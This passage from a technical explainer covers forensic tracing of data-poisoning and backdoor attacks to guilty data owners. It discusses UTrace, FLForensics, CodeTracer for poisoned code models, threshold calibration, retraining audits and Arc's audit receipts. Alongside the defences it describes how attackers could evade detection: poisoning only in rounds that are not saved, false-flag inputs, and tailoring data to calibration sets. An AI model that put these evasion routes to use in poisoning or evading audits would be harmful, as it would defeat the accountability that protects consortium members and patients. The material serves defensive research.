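Doubling the number of owners to 20 still left neither method better across all attacks. With eight guilty owners, gradient scores identified 60% of them after a subpopulation attack, while unlearning identified none. After a simple backdoor, gradient scores identified 43% and unlearning identified all of them. Gradient scores still have the clearest advantage against attacks aimed at unlearning itself, where they kept ranking the guilty owners first.

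These results come from the 2024 version of the paper, which presents UTrace as the gradient method and reports that, unlike unlearning, it still works when poison is spread over several owners. A September 2025 revision treats gradient scores and unlearning as two parts of UTrace, and describes unlearning as especially effective against distributed attacks. The 2024 results give some support to both of these seemingly contradictory claims. With a fixed threshold, unlearning often missed distributed attacks, but its rankings were perfect for the simple backdoor with four guilty owners out of ten and with eight out of 20. According to the 2024 version's own appendix, approximate unlearning also offers some protection against shared poison that exact retraining lacks. The later view seems to fit the evidence better, since each method found owners that the other missed.

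### What the gradient record costs

Preparing the gradients in MPC took 374 hours assuming the servers follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that cheat. This is about half the time unlearning took. Both methods go through the full dataset about 50 times, but unlearning needs forward and backward passes through the whole network, while computing last-layer gradients takes little more than the forward pass.

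The gradient record's advantage over unlearning grows with the number of owners. It takes 50 passes however many owners share the data, while unlearning a hundred owners would take 500.

UTrace takes longer than unlearning to trace an incident. With protection against cheating servers, a UTrace audit took 187 to 217 seconds on a local network and a little over six hours with servers far apart, compared with 27 seconds and 73 minutes for unlearning. UTrace is slower because it has to run the incident through 50 saved models, while unlearning needs only one model per owner. On a local network, UTrace's slower audits would cancel out the time it saves in preparation only after more than 25,000 incidents.

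Much of the remaining computation in an audit goes into the cosine, because division and square roots are slow on secret shares. Rose and colleagues therefore use TracIn's plain product to pick each owner's 512 highest-scoring images, and calculate the cosine only for those. This shortcut can discard the poisoned images, because the plain product gives higher scores to images with large gradients, as the example with two parameters showed. On film reviews it failed to select the poisoned examples, so they had to calculate every cosine.

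### Federated learning: scoring the updates

In federated learning, the server has no scans to calculate gradients from, but each update shows directly which way a hospital's data moved the model. FLForensics scores these updates instead. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first tracing method for this setting.

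By default, the server saves the shared model and every owner's update once every ten rounds. When someone reports an incident, the score for hospital $i$ is

$$s_i = -\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(G_{t-1};\hat z)^{\top}\Delta_{i,t},$$

where the sum covers the saved rounds in which the hospital took part, $G_{t-1}$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the hospital's update and $\alpha_t$ is the step size that the server applied. The minus sign is there because an update, unlike a gradient, already points the way the model moved. Jia and colleagues scale every update to the same length, so a hospital can't change its score by exaggerating or shrinking its updates.

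This score alone doesn't separate guilty hospitals from honest ones with many scans that carry the same label as the wrong answer. If nearly all of hospital 4's patients are healthy, its updates push the model towards "clear" on every scan, including the misread one. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way but with a neutral input in place of the incident. An image of random noise labelled "clear" is enough. Hospital 4's updates also push the model towards "clear" on the noise, while a backdoor should affect only inputs with the trigger.

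The server then groups owners whose pairs of scores are similar, using a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. It sets aside every group whose average $s$ is zero or negative. For each remaining group it divides the total of $s'$ by the total of $s$, and it does the same for all of these groups together. A group whose ratio is no higher than the overall one is accused. Suppose two guilty hospitals score 0.8 on the incident and 0.1 on the noise, and three honest hospitals with mostly healthy patients score 0.7 and 0.9:

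| Group | Total $s$ | Total $s'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guilty hospitals | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Three honest hospitals | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.29 |
| Both groups together | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.78 |

The server accuses the first group and clears the second.

This rule always leads to an accusation if any group has a positive average score, even when the incident is an ordinary mistake and all the owners are honest. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a separate check that treats the incident as an ordinary mistake if every remaining group scores about the same on it as on the neutral input.

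### How strong the federated guarantee is

Jia and colleagues prove that guilty owners score at least as high on the incident as honest owners who have few examples of the target label. They also prove that the difference $s'_i-s_i$ is never larger for a guilty owner than for an honest one. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- In every saved round, a guilty owner's update, applied alone, would leave the loss on the incident's wrong answer no higher than an honest owner's update would.
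- Applied alone, the guilty owner's update would also leave the loss on the neutral input no lower.
- The loss changes in a straight line over the length of one update.
- Every owner takes part in every saved round, and the neutral input is a real example of the target label.

When the loss is treated as linear, the first assumption means that $\nabla\ell^{\top}\Delta$ is no larger for the guilty owner in any saved round. Multiplying by $-\alpha_t$ and summing over the rounds gives the first result, and the second follows in the same way.

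The conclusion therefore comes close to restating the assumptions. It also allows ties, and it doesn't show that the clustering will correctly separate guilty owners from honest ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice, so most of the support for the method comes from the experiments.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on each of five datasets, four of images and one of tweets. Most tests had 100 owners, 20% of them malicious. With random noise as the neutral input, FLForensics classified every owner correctly in 11 of the 15 cases and at least 95% of them in the other four. Adding the second score reduced the number of honest owners falsely accused after a simple backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 from ten of 80 to none.

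The method still worked when 40% of the owners were malicious (it missed 5% of them) and when the owners' data differed more than usual (it missed 15%). It also worked when the server combined updates by the median or by other robust rules, even though the score is calculated as if each update had its full effect on the model.

Saving 150 rounds took 15.2 gigabytes on CIFAR-10, with a much smaller network than ResNet-18. For ten hospitals training ResNet-18 over 50 rounds, saving everything would take about 25 gigabytes. Saving 10 rounds instead of 150 lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 100% to 97%. The method can't work under secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates.

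The clustering is less certain to suit ten hospitals. A single guilty hospital may not belong to any group, in which case the server compares its ratio with one calculated from the groups that have positive scores. If no group has a positive score, the server has nothing to compare it with. With so few owners, an auditor might learn more by plotting the ten pairs of scores.

### Attackers who know about the scores

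A malicious owner could try to avoid detection by sending poisoned updates in only some rounds. When malicious owners in Jia and colleagues' tests attacked in a random half of the rounds, the attack succeeded 55% of the time and FLForensics missed 10% of those owners. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and FLForensics missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker faces a dilemma, because whatever hides the attack also weakens it. This is true of average success rates, but 20% may be enough for an attacker who can try many scans.

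These attackers chose their rounds at regular intervals or at random. An attacker who knew which rounds the server saved could send clean updates in those rounds and poison the other nine in ten, so the saved updates would show no push towards the error. The server can make this harder by secretly choosing at random which rounds to save, or prevent it by saving every round. An advantage of saved updates over retraining is that a guilty hospital can't go back and change what it sent.

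Checkpoints create a similar weakness in UTrace. Rose and colleagues space them evenly because nobody knows in advance when a model will learn an attack, and they warn that this may miss an attack learned very early or very late. Weighting checkpoints by learning rate makes late learning harder to detect. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes and cut the learning rate to a tenth after ten passes, with further cuts later. If the checkpoints cover all 30 passes evenly, the first ten passes supply about 90% of the weight.

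More fundamentally, the method assumes that poisoned examples line up with the incident. Rose and colleagues point out that they could instead change the network's earlier layers and so help the attack only indirectly. The split into two factors shows why this would be hard to detect from the last layer, since a poisoned scan with features unlike the incident's would get a low score however much damage it did. None of the attacks they tested worked this way, and they leave open whether such an attack is possible.

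A high score also doesn't establish that the error depended on the owner's data. An honest hospital's scans can score high because they resemble the incident, and the error might have happened without them. The auditor can check this by retraining once without any of the hospitals that scored high. If A and B stand out, leaving out both takes $0.8C$ of computation, compared with $36C$ for leaving out every possible pair. If the error disappears, the auditor has confirmed a case of shared poison that leaving out single hospitals would have missed. Gradient scores may be most useful for choosing which group to test by retraining.

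### When nobody kept the gradients

Companies that train large language models usually don't save gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* gives this as the reason gradient-based tracing doesn't apply to systems such as OpenAI's Codex, which writes code. The objection is weaker if the company still has the training data and some checkpoints, because it can then calculate the gradients after the incident. This takes one pass through the data for each checkpoint, which may still be too much computation with millions of files and a large model.

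The paper's own method, CodeTracer, compares the content of the training data with the bad output. A language model first writes a structured description of the insecure code that the compromised system suggested, including how it might be disguised. A second model turns code into lists of numbers, so CodeTracer can find the training files with the most similar passages. The language model then checks whether each of these files contains the same unsafe behaviour. The tests used 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. The paper reports high accuracy with few false identifications.

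An auditor could use CodeTracer to trace an attack to an owner by counting the flagged files from each owner. The method depends on the poison resembling the output it causes. That is a reasonable assumption for code, since a model usually learns an insecure function call from examples that contain it, but a clean-label image may show nothing that a reader would connect with the error. CodeTracer also has to read the training data, so it can't replace a gradient record in MPC, where nobody may look at the data.

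## From a score to an accusation

A ranking always puts some hospital first, even when the incident is an ordinary error by a model that nobody poisoned. Before anyone blames that hospital, the auditor needs to know how high honest hospitals score on ordinary errors, and whether the error under investigation disappears without that hospital's data.

### Setting a threshold on ordinary errors

One way to set a threshold is to score owners for errors that no attacker caused. Rose and colleagues trained models on different random samples of clean data and scored the owners for these models' ordinary mistakes. They then set the threshold so that an innocent owner's score would exceed it only 0.1% of the time, a rate they kept low because a false accusation can have legal consequences.

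Estimating such a rare event takes many scores. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes 700 errors on 10,000 test images. With ten owners, that gives 7,000 scores. Only the top seven lie above the 0.1% threshold, and all seven could come from one unusual hospital.

A real consortium also can't be sure that its own data is clean, so it can't train clean models on it. It could instead score the deployed model's errors on scans that a trusted doctor has checked. A backdoor should contribute little to those errors, because the scans don't carry the trigger.

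The auditor should choose these calibration scans after training, because a guilty hospital that knew them in advance might shape its data around them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, used a similar attack on cryptographic schemes that certify a model's behaviour on a fixed audit dataset. They engineered the training data so that a model was certified at over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind.

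A threshold from clean models may also be wrong for a poisoned one, since a backdoor can change honest owners' scores too. In Rose and colleagues' tests with 20 owners, two of them guilty, the target rate of false accusations among innocent owners was 0.1%. With unlearning, the rate was 2.4% after a simple backdoor attack. Gradient scores came closer to the target, but the rate still reached 0.4% after a subpopulation attack.

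Rose and colleagues standardise the scores before applying the threshold. If an auditor does this by measuring how many standard deviations each score lies above the average of the ten, guilty owners make each other harder to detect. Suppose all honest hospitals score 0 and all guilty ones score 1. A single guilty hospital is then 3 standard deviations above the average, but four guilty hospitals are each only 1.2 above it. A threshold of 2.5 flags the single guilty hospital but none of the four. An effect like this may partly explain why fixed thresholds missed so many owners who had ranked first.

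### When owners' data differ

Rose and colleagues' owners had nearly identical mixtures of data, whereas Jia and colleagues gave theirs different mixtures. In most of their tests on images, Jia and colleagues divided the owners into ten groups, one for each label, and sent half of the images with each label to the matching group. About half of each owner's images therefore had its group's label.

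When their method scored only the incident, it accused ten honest owners on CIFAR-10. These were probably the group whose main label was the attacker's target, since each group had ten owners. The method also accused 10% to 16% of honest owners in most of the other tests. Shan and colleagues' clustering method did no better, even with access to all the data, and accused 37.5% of honest owners in one test on photographs of fruit.

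The second score, which uses a neutral input, prevented most of these false accusations when the attack worked. But with a black trigger that had no effect on the model, the method missed all 20 attackers and again accused ten honest owners. An audit of an ordinary error could go wrong in the same way.

A shared threshold has this problem with any score. Suppose most hospitals' scores on ordinary errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 3.09 flags each of them on 0.1% of those errors. Hospital 4 treats mostly healthy patients, and when the model wrongly answers "clear", its scores average 1.5 with the same spread. The same threshold flags hospital 4 on 5.6% of these errors, 56 times as often as intended.

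The auditor could give each hospital its own threshold, based on ordinary errors with the same wrong answer. But a guilty hospital could then raise its threshold by adding many harmless scans with that label. Comparing a hospital's score for the attack with its score on a neutral input is harder to exploit this way, because the extra scans should raise both scores.

### False accusations over many audits

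Even a well-calibrated threshold produces false accusations if the consortium audits enough errors. Suppose the audit of a harmless error flags each of $m$ innocent hospitals with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false accusation is

$$1-(1-p)^m = 1-0.999^{10} \approx 0.01.$$

With ten owners, an audit of a harmless error has about a 1% chance of producing a false accusation. With 1,000 owners, the chance would be 63%.

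Scores for the same incident may not be independent, since they all come from one model. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false flags, which for ten hospitals is $mp = 0.01$ per audit, so the chance of at least one can't exceed 1%. If the flags always occurred together, that chance would be only 0.1%, but the audit would then falsely accuse all ten hospitals.

How much the consortium can trust an accusation also depends on what share of the audited errors are attacks. Suppose each attack has one guilty hospital and the score flags that hospital 90% of the time.

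| Share of audited errors that are attacks | Correct accusations per 1,000 audits | False accusations per 1,000 audits | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

A consortium that audits every misread scan will therefore accuse mostly innocent hospitals, unless attacks are common.

Screening out ordinary errors first would help. The clustering method of Shan and colleagues raised no false alarms in 500 trials on ordinary mistakes, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

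Jia and colleagues' check for ordinary errors counts a group's two scores as similar if neither is more than five times the other. The check was right for 49 of 50 ordinary errors and 48 of 50 attacks. With samples this small, even one mistake in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%.

### Confirming the suspects by retraining

The auditor can start with a score that takes little compute, then run a small number of exact retrainings. The two-stage audit below is derived from the methods described so far and is not a published standard.

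1. Rank the hospitals with gradient scores or unlearning, and take the top $k$ as suspects.
2. Retrain once without any of the suspects' data.
3. If the error disappears, retrain $k$ more times, adding one suspect's data back each time.

This takes $k+1$ runs instead of $m$. If the hospitals are equal in size and one full training run costs $C$, the total is

$$C\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)+kC\left(1-\frac{k-1}{m}\right)=C\left(1+k-\frac{k^2}{m}\right).$$

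For three suspects among ten hospitals, that is $3.1C$, compared with $9C$ for leaving out each hospital in turn. For five suspects among 100 owners, it is $5.75C$, compared with $99C$.

The procedure also works when more than one owner holds poisoned data. Suppose hospitals A and B each hold 150 poisoned scans, and the first stage picks A, B and D, although D is innocent.

| Data used for training | If 100 poisoned scans suffice | If the attack needs 200 |
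|---|---|---|
| All ten hospitals | Error | Error |
| Without A, B and D | No error | No error |
| A added back | Error | No error |
| B added back | Error | No error |
| D added back | No error | No error |

If 100 scans are enough for the attack, the auditor can identify A and B and clear D in four runs, whereas ordinary leave-one-out would have cleared all three. If the attack needs 200 scans, adding back any one suspect alone doesn't bring back the error. The auditor then has to add the suspects back in pairs, which takes three more runs, and the error returns only with A and B together.

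With $k$ suspects, testing every group takes $2^k-1$ runs, or seven for three suspects. The auditor can calculate the suspects' Shapley values from these runs. Every model trains on the seven other hospitals' data, so it avoids most of the ordinary mistakes of models trained on only one or two hospitals' scans.

The audit fails if the first stage misses a guilty hospital that holds enough poisoned scans to cause the error by itself. Suppose 100 poisoned scans are enough, and hospital E also holds 150. The error then persists after the auditor removes A, B and D, as it might if nobody had poisoned the data. The auditor can keep removing hospitals in ranked order until the error disappears, but each removal takes another run.

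If E holds only 50 poisoned scans, the auditor gets no warning. The error disappears without A, B and D, the audit correctly identifies A and B, and E stays in the consortium.

Jia and colleagues identified 18 of the 20 guilty owners in the first stage of a CIFAR-10 experiment and accused no innocent ones. When they retrained the model without those 18 owners' data, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. The remaining 5.6% could come from the two missed owners or from images that the model would misclassify anyway. The researchers didn't add owners back one at a time, so the result doesn't test the last step.

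Retraining should also reduce false accusations. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of innocent suspects, false accusations would fall from ten in 1,000 audits to one in 2,000. That assumes the two stages make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because an honest hospital whose scans resemble the incident may both score high and have a real effect on the error. As with leave-one-out, the auditor should repeat the runs with new seeds and check the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen scans.

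### Cause and intent

Suppose retraining confirms that hospital 7's data caused the error. A technician may have mislabelled a batch of scans by mistake, an intruder may have changed the labels, or the hospital may have mislabelled the scans deliberately. If all three produce the same dataset, they also produce the same scores and the same retrained models, so a more accurate attribution method would not help distinguish them.

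The auditor needs records of where the data came from and who changed it. Shan and colleagues point out that training data often passes through several collectors, labellers and brokers. An attacker can also break into a server after the consortium has screened the data but before training starts. If the labels in hospital 7's own records differ from those in the training set, someone changed them along the way, and access logs may show who. Shan and colleagues consider keeping reliable records of this kind an open problem, and want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision.

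The consortium needs less evidence to fix the model than to punish hospital 7, because it can correct or remove the harmful scans whatever the explanation. The hospital needs better checks if it made a labelling mistake, and better security if someone broke in. Expelling it makes sense if it acted deliberately or keeps failing to protect its data.

### False reports and how Arc limits them

Someone who wants to damage hospital 4's reputation could invent an incident that the model never produced. Arc, the MPC system in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama et al.), prevents this by linking the hospitals' cryptographic commitments to their data with commitments to the model and each prediction.

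The servers check that the data entering training matches the hospitals' commitments, then commit to the finished model. The hospitals sign the list of commitments. A doctor who later asks for a prediction gets the answer and a receipt containing these commitments and signatures, plus commitments to the scan and the answer.

To request an audit, the doctor submits the receipt, the scan and the answer. The servers check these first, then the model, then each hospital's data. If anything doesn't match, the protocol stops and identifies whoever supplied the wrong input. Lycklama and colleagues prove that nobody can forge a receipt that incriminates an honest party, as long as at least one server in each computation is honest.

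The check on the data has to be cheap, because recomputing a standard hash inside MPC is slow. Arc treats an owner's $d$ numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial,

$$g(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j z^j,$$

and the owner commits to $g$. During the audit, the servers pick a random point $\beta$ and calculate $g(\beta)$ from their shares of the data. This needs only addition and multiplication by public numbers, which each server can do alone. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial has the same value at $\beta$. A random number added to both sides keeps $g(\beta)$ secret.

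For example, the data (2, 5) gives $g(3)=2\cdot3+5\cdot9=51$. If the owner enters (2, 4) instead, the value is 42 and the check fails. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, and $\beta$ comes from a set of about $10^{76}$ numbers, so even for CIFAR-10, which has about 150 million numbers, the chance of a false match is below $10^{-60}$.

Arc adds little to training time. With servers that follow the protocol on a local network, it added 5 seconds to a 119-second pass through the data for a small model that predicts income. For BERT it added 11 minutes to 5.4 days, while an approach based on the standard hash SHA-3 added 1.1 days. The relative overhead is much larger for predictions, where the checks took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. They still took only a few seconds for small models and a few minutes for BERT. The receipt for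 each prediction was 720 bytes in the tests, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset.

A valid receipt proves that the model gave this answer for this scan, but not that the scan is genuine or the answer wrong. Someone could alter a scan until the model misreads it, obtain a real receipt and then report the error. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack when the altered input makes the audit blame an innocent owner. They expect it to be difficult, because the attacker would have to fool both the model and the audit and would need access to the training data. UTrace might be vulnerable, since a scan whose features resemble hospital 4's "clear" scans would give that hospital a high score. Jia and colleagues leave such attacks on their own method to future work. The consortium can make false flag attacks harder by comparing the reported scan with the original from the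 scanner and having a second doctor confirm the error.

The consortium also has to trust whoever runs the audit. In *FHorgEt*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) warn that a server can claim to have unlearned someone's data while keeping the original model. In an audit based on unlearning, a server could protect hospital 7 this way, because the unchanged model would make that hospital look innocent. Their system prevents this, if at least one server is honest, by having several servers carry out the unlearning on encrypted data. Arc offers similar protection by running the audit itself in MPC.

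### What published scores reveal

An audit can reveal private information even if every server is honest, because its result depends on private data. Arc limits this leakage by auditing only predictions that the system made, and only with methods on an approved list.

Scoring whole owners instead of single scans makes it harder to identify a patient, but someone can still do so if only a few scans determine the score. Suppose someone has a healthy acquaintance's scan, gets the correct answer "clear" and falsely reports it as an error. If hospital 4 trained on the same scan with the label "clear", that scan has a cosine of 1 with the reported incident. Suppose the hospital's next most similar scans all have a cosine of 0.25. If the hospital's score is its single highest cosine, the scan raises it from 0.25 to 1. If the score is the average of the 32 highest, it rises only from 0.25 to 0.27,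 which would be hard to notice without a score to compare it with. Counting more scans protects privacy, but it can hide a small amount of poison.

Repeated audits can also reveal what kinds of patients a hospital treats. If hospital 4 ranks first whenever someone disputes a scan showing a rare disease, it probably treats many patients with that disease. Limiting the number of audits per person would make this harder to infer.

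The consortium can also publish less. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten hospitals, so one ranking can carry up to 22 bits of information. If the threshold flags each hospital independently for 0.1% of ordinary errors, the list of accused hospitals is empty for about 99% of those errors and carries only about 0.1 bits on average. A sensible rule would be to publish only the list and give the full ranking to the auditor, who needs it to choose suspects for retraining. In MPC the retrained models can also stay secret, since the auditor only needs to know whether the error is still there.

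The training record also needs protection. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that storing owners' updates adds a privacy risk, because someone who breaks into the server after training could take updates that would otherwise be unavailable. The consortium could delete the updates after a fixed period, but it could not then trace incidents discovered later.
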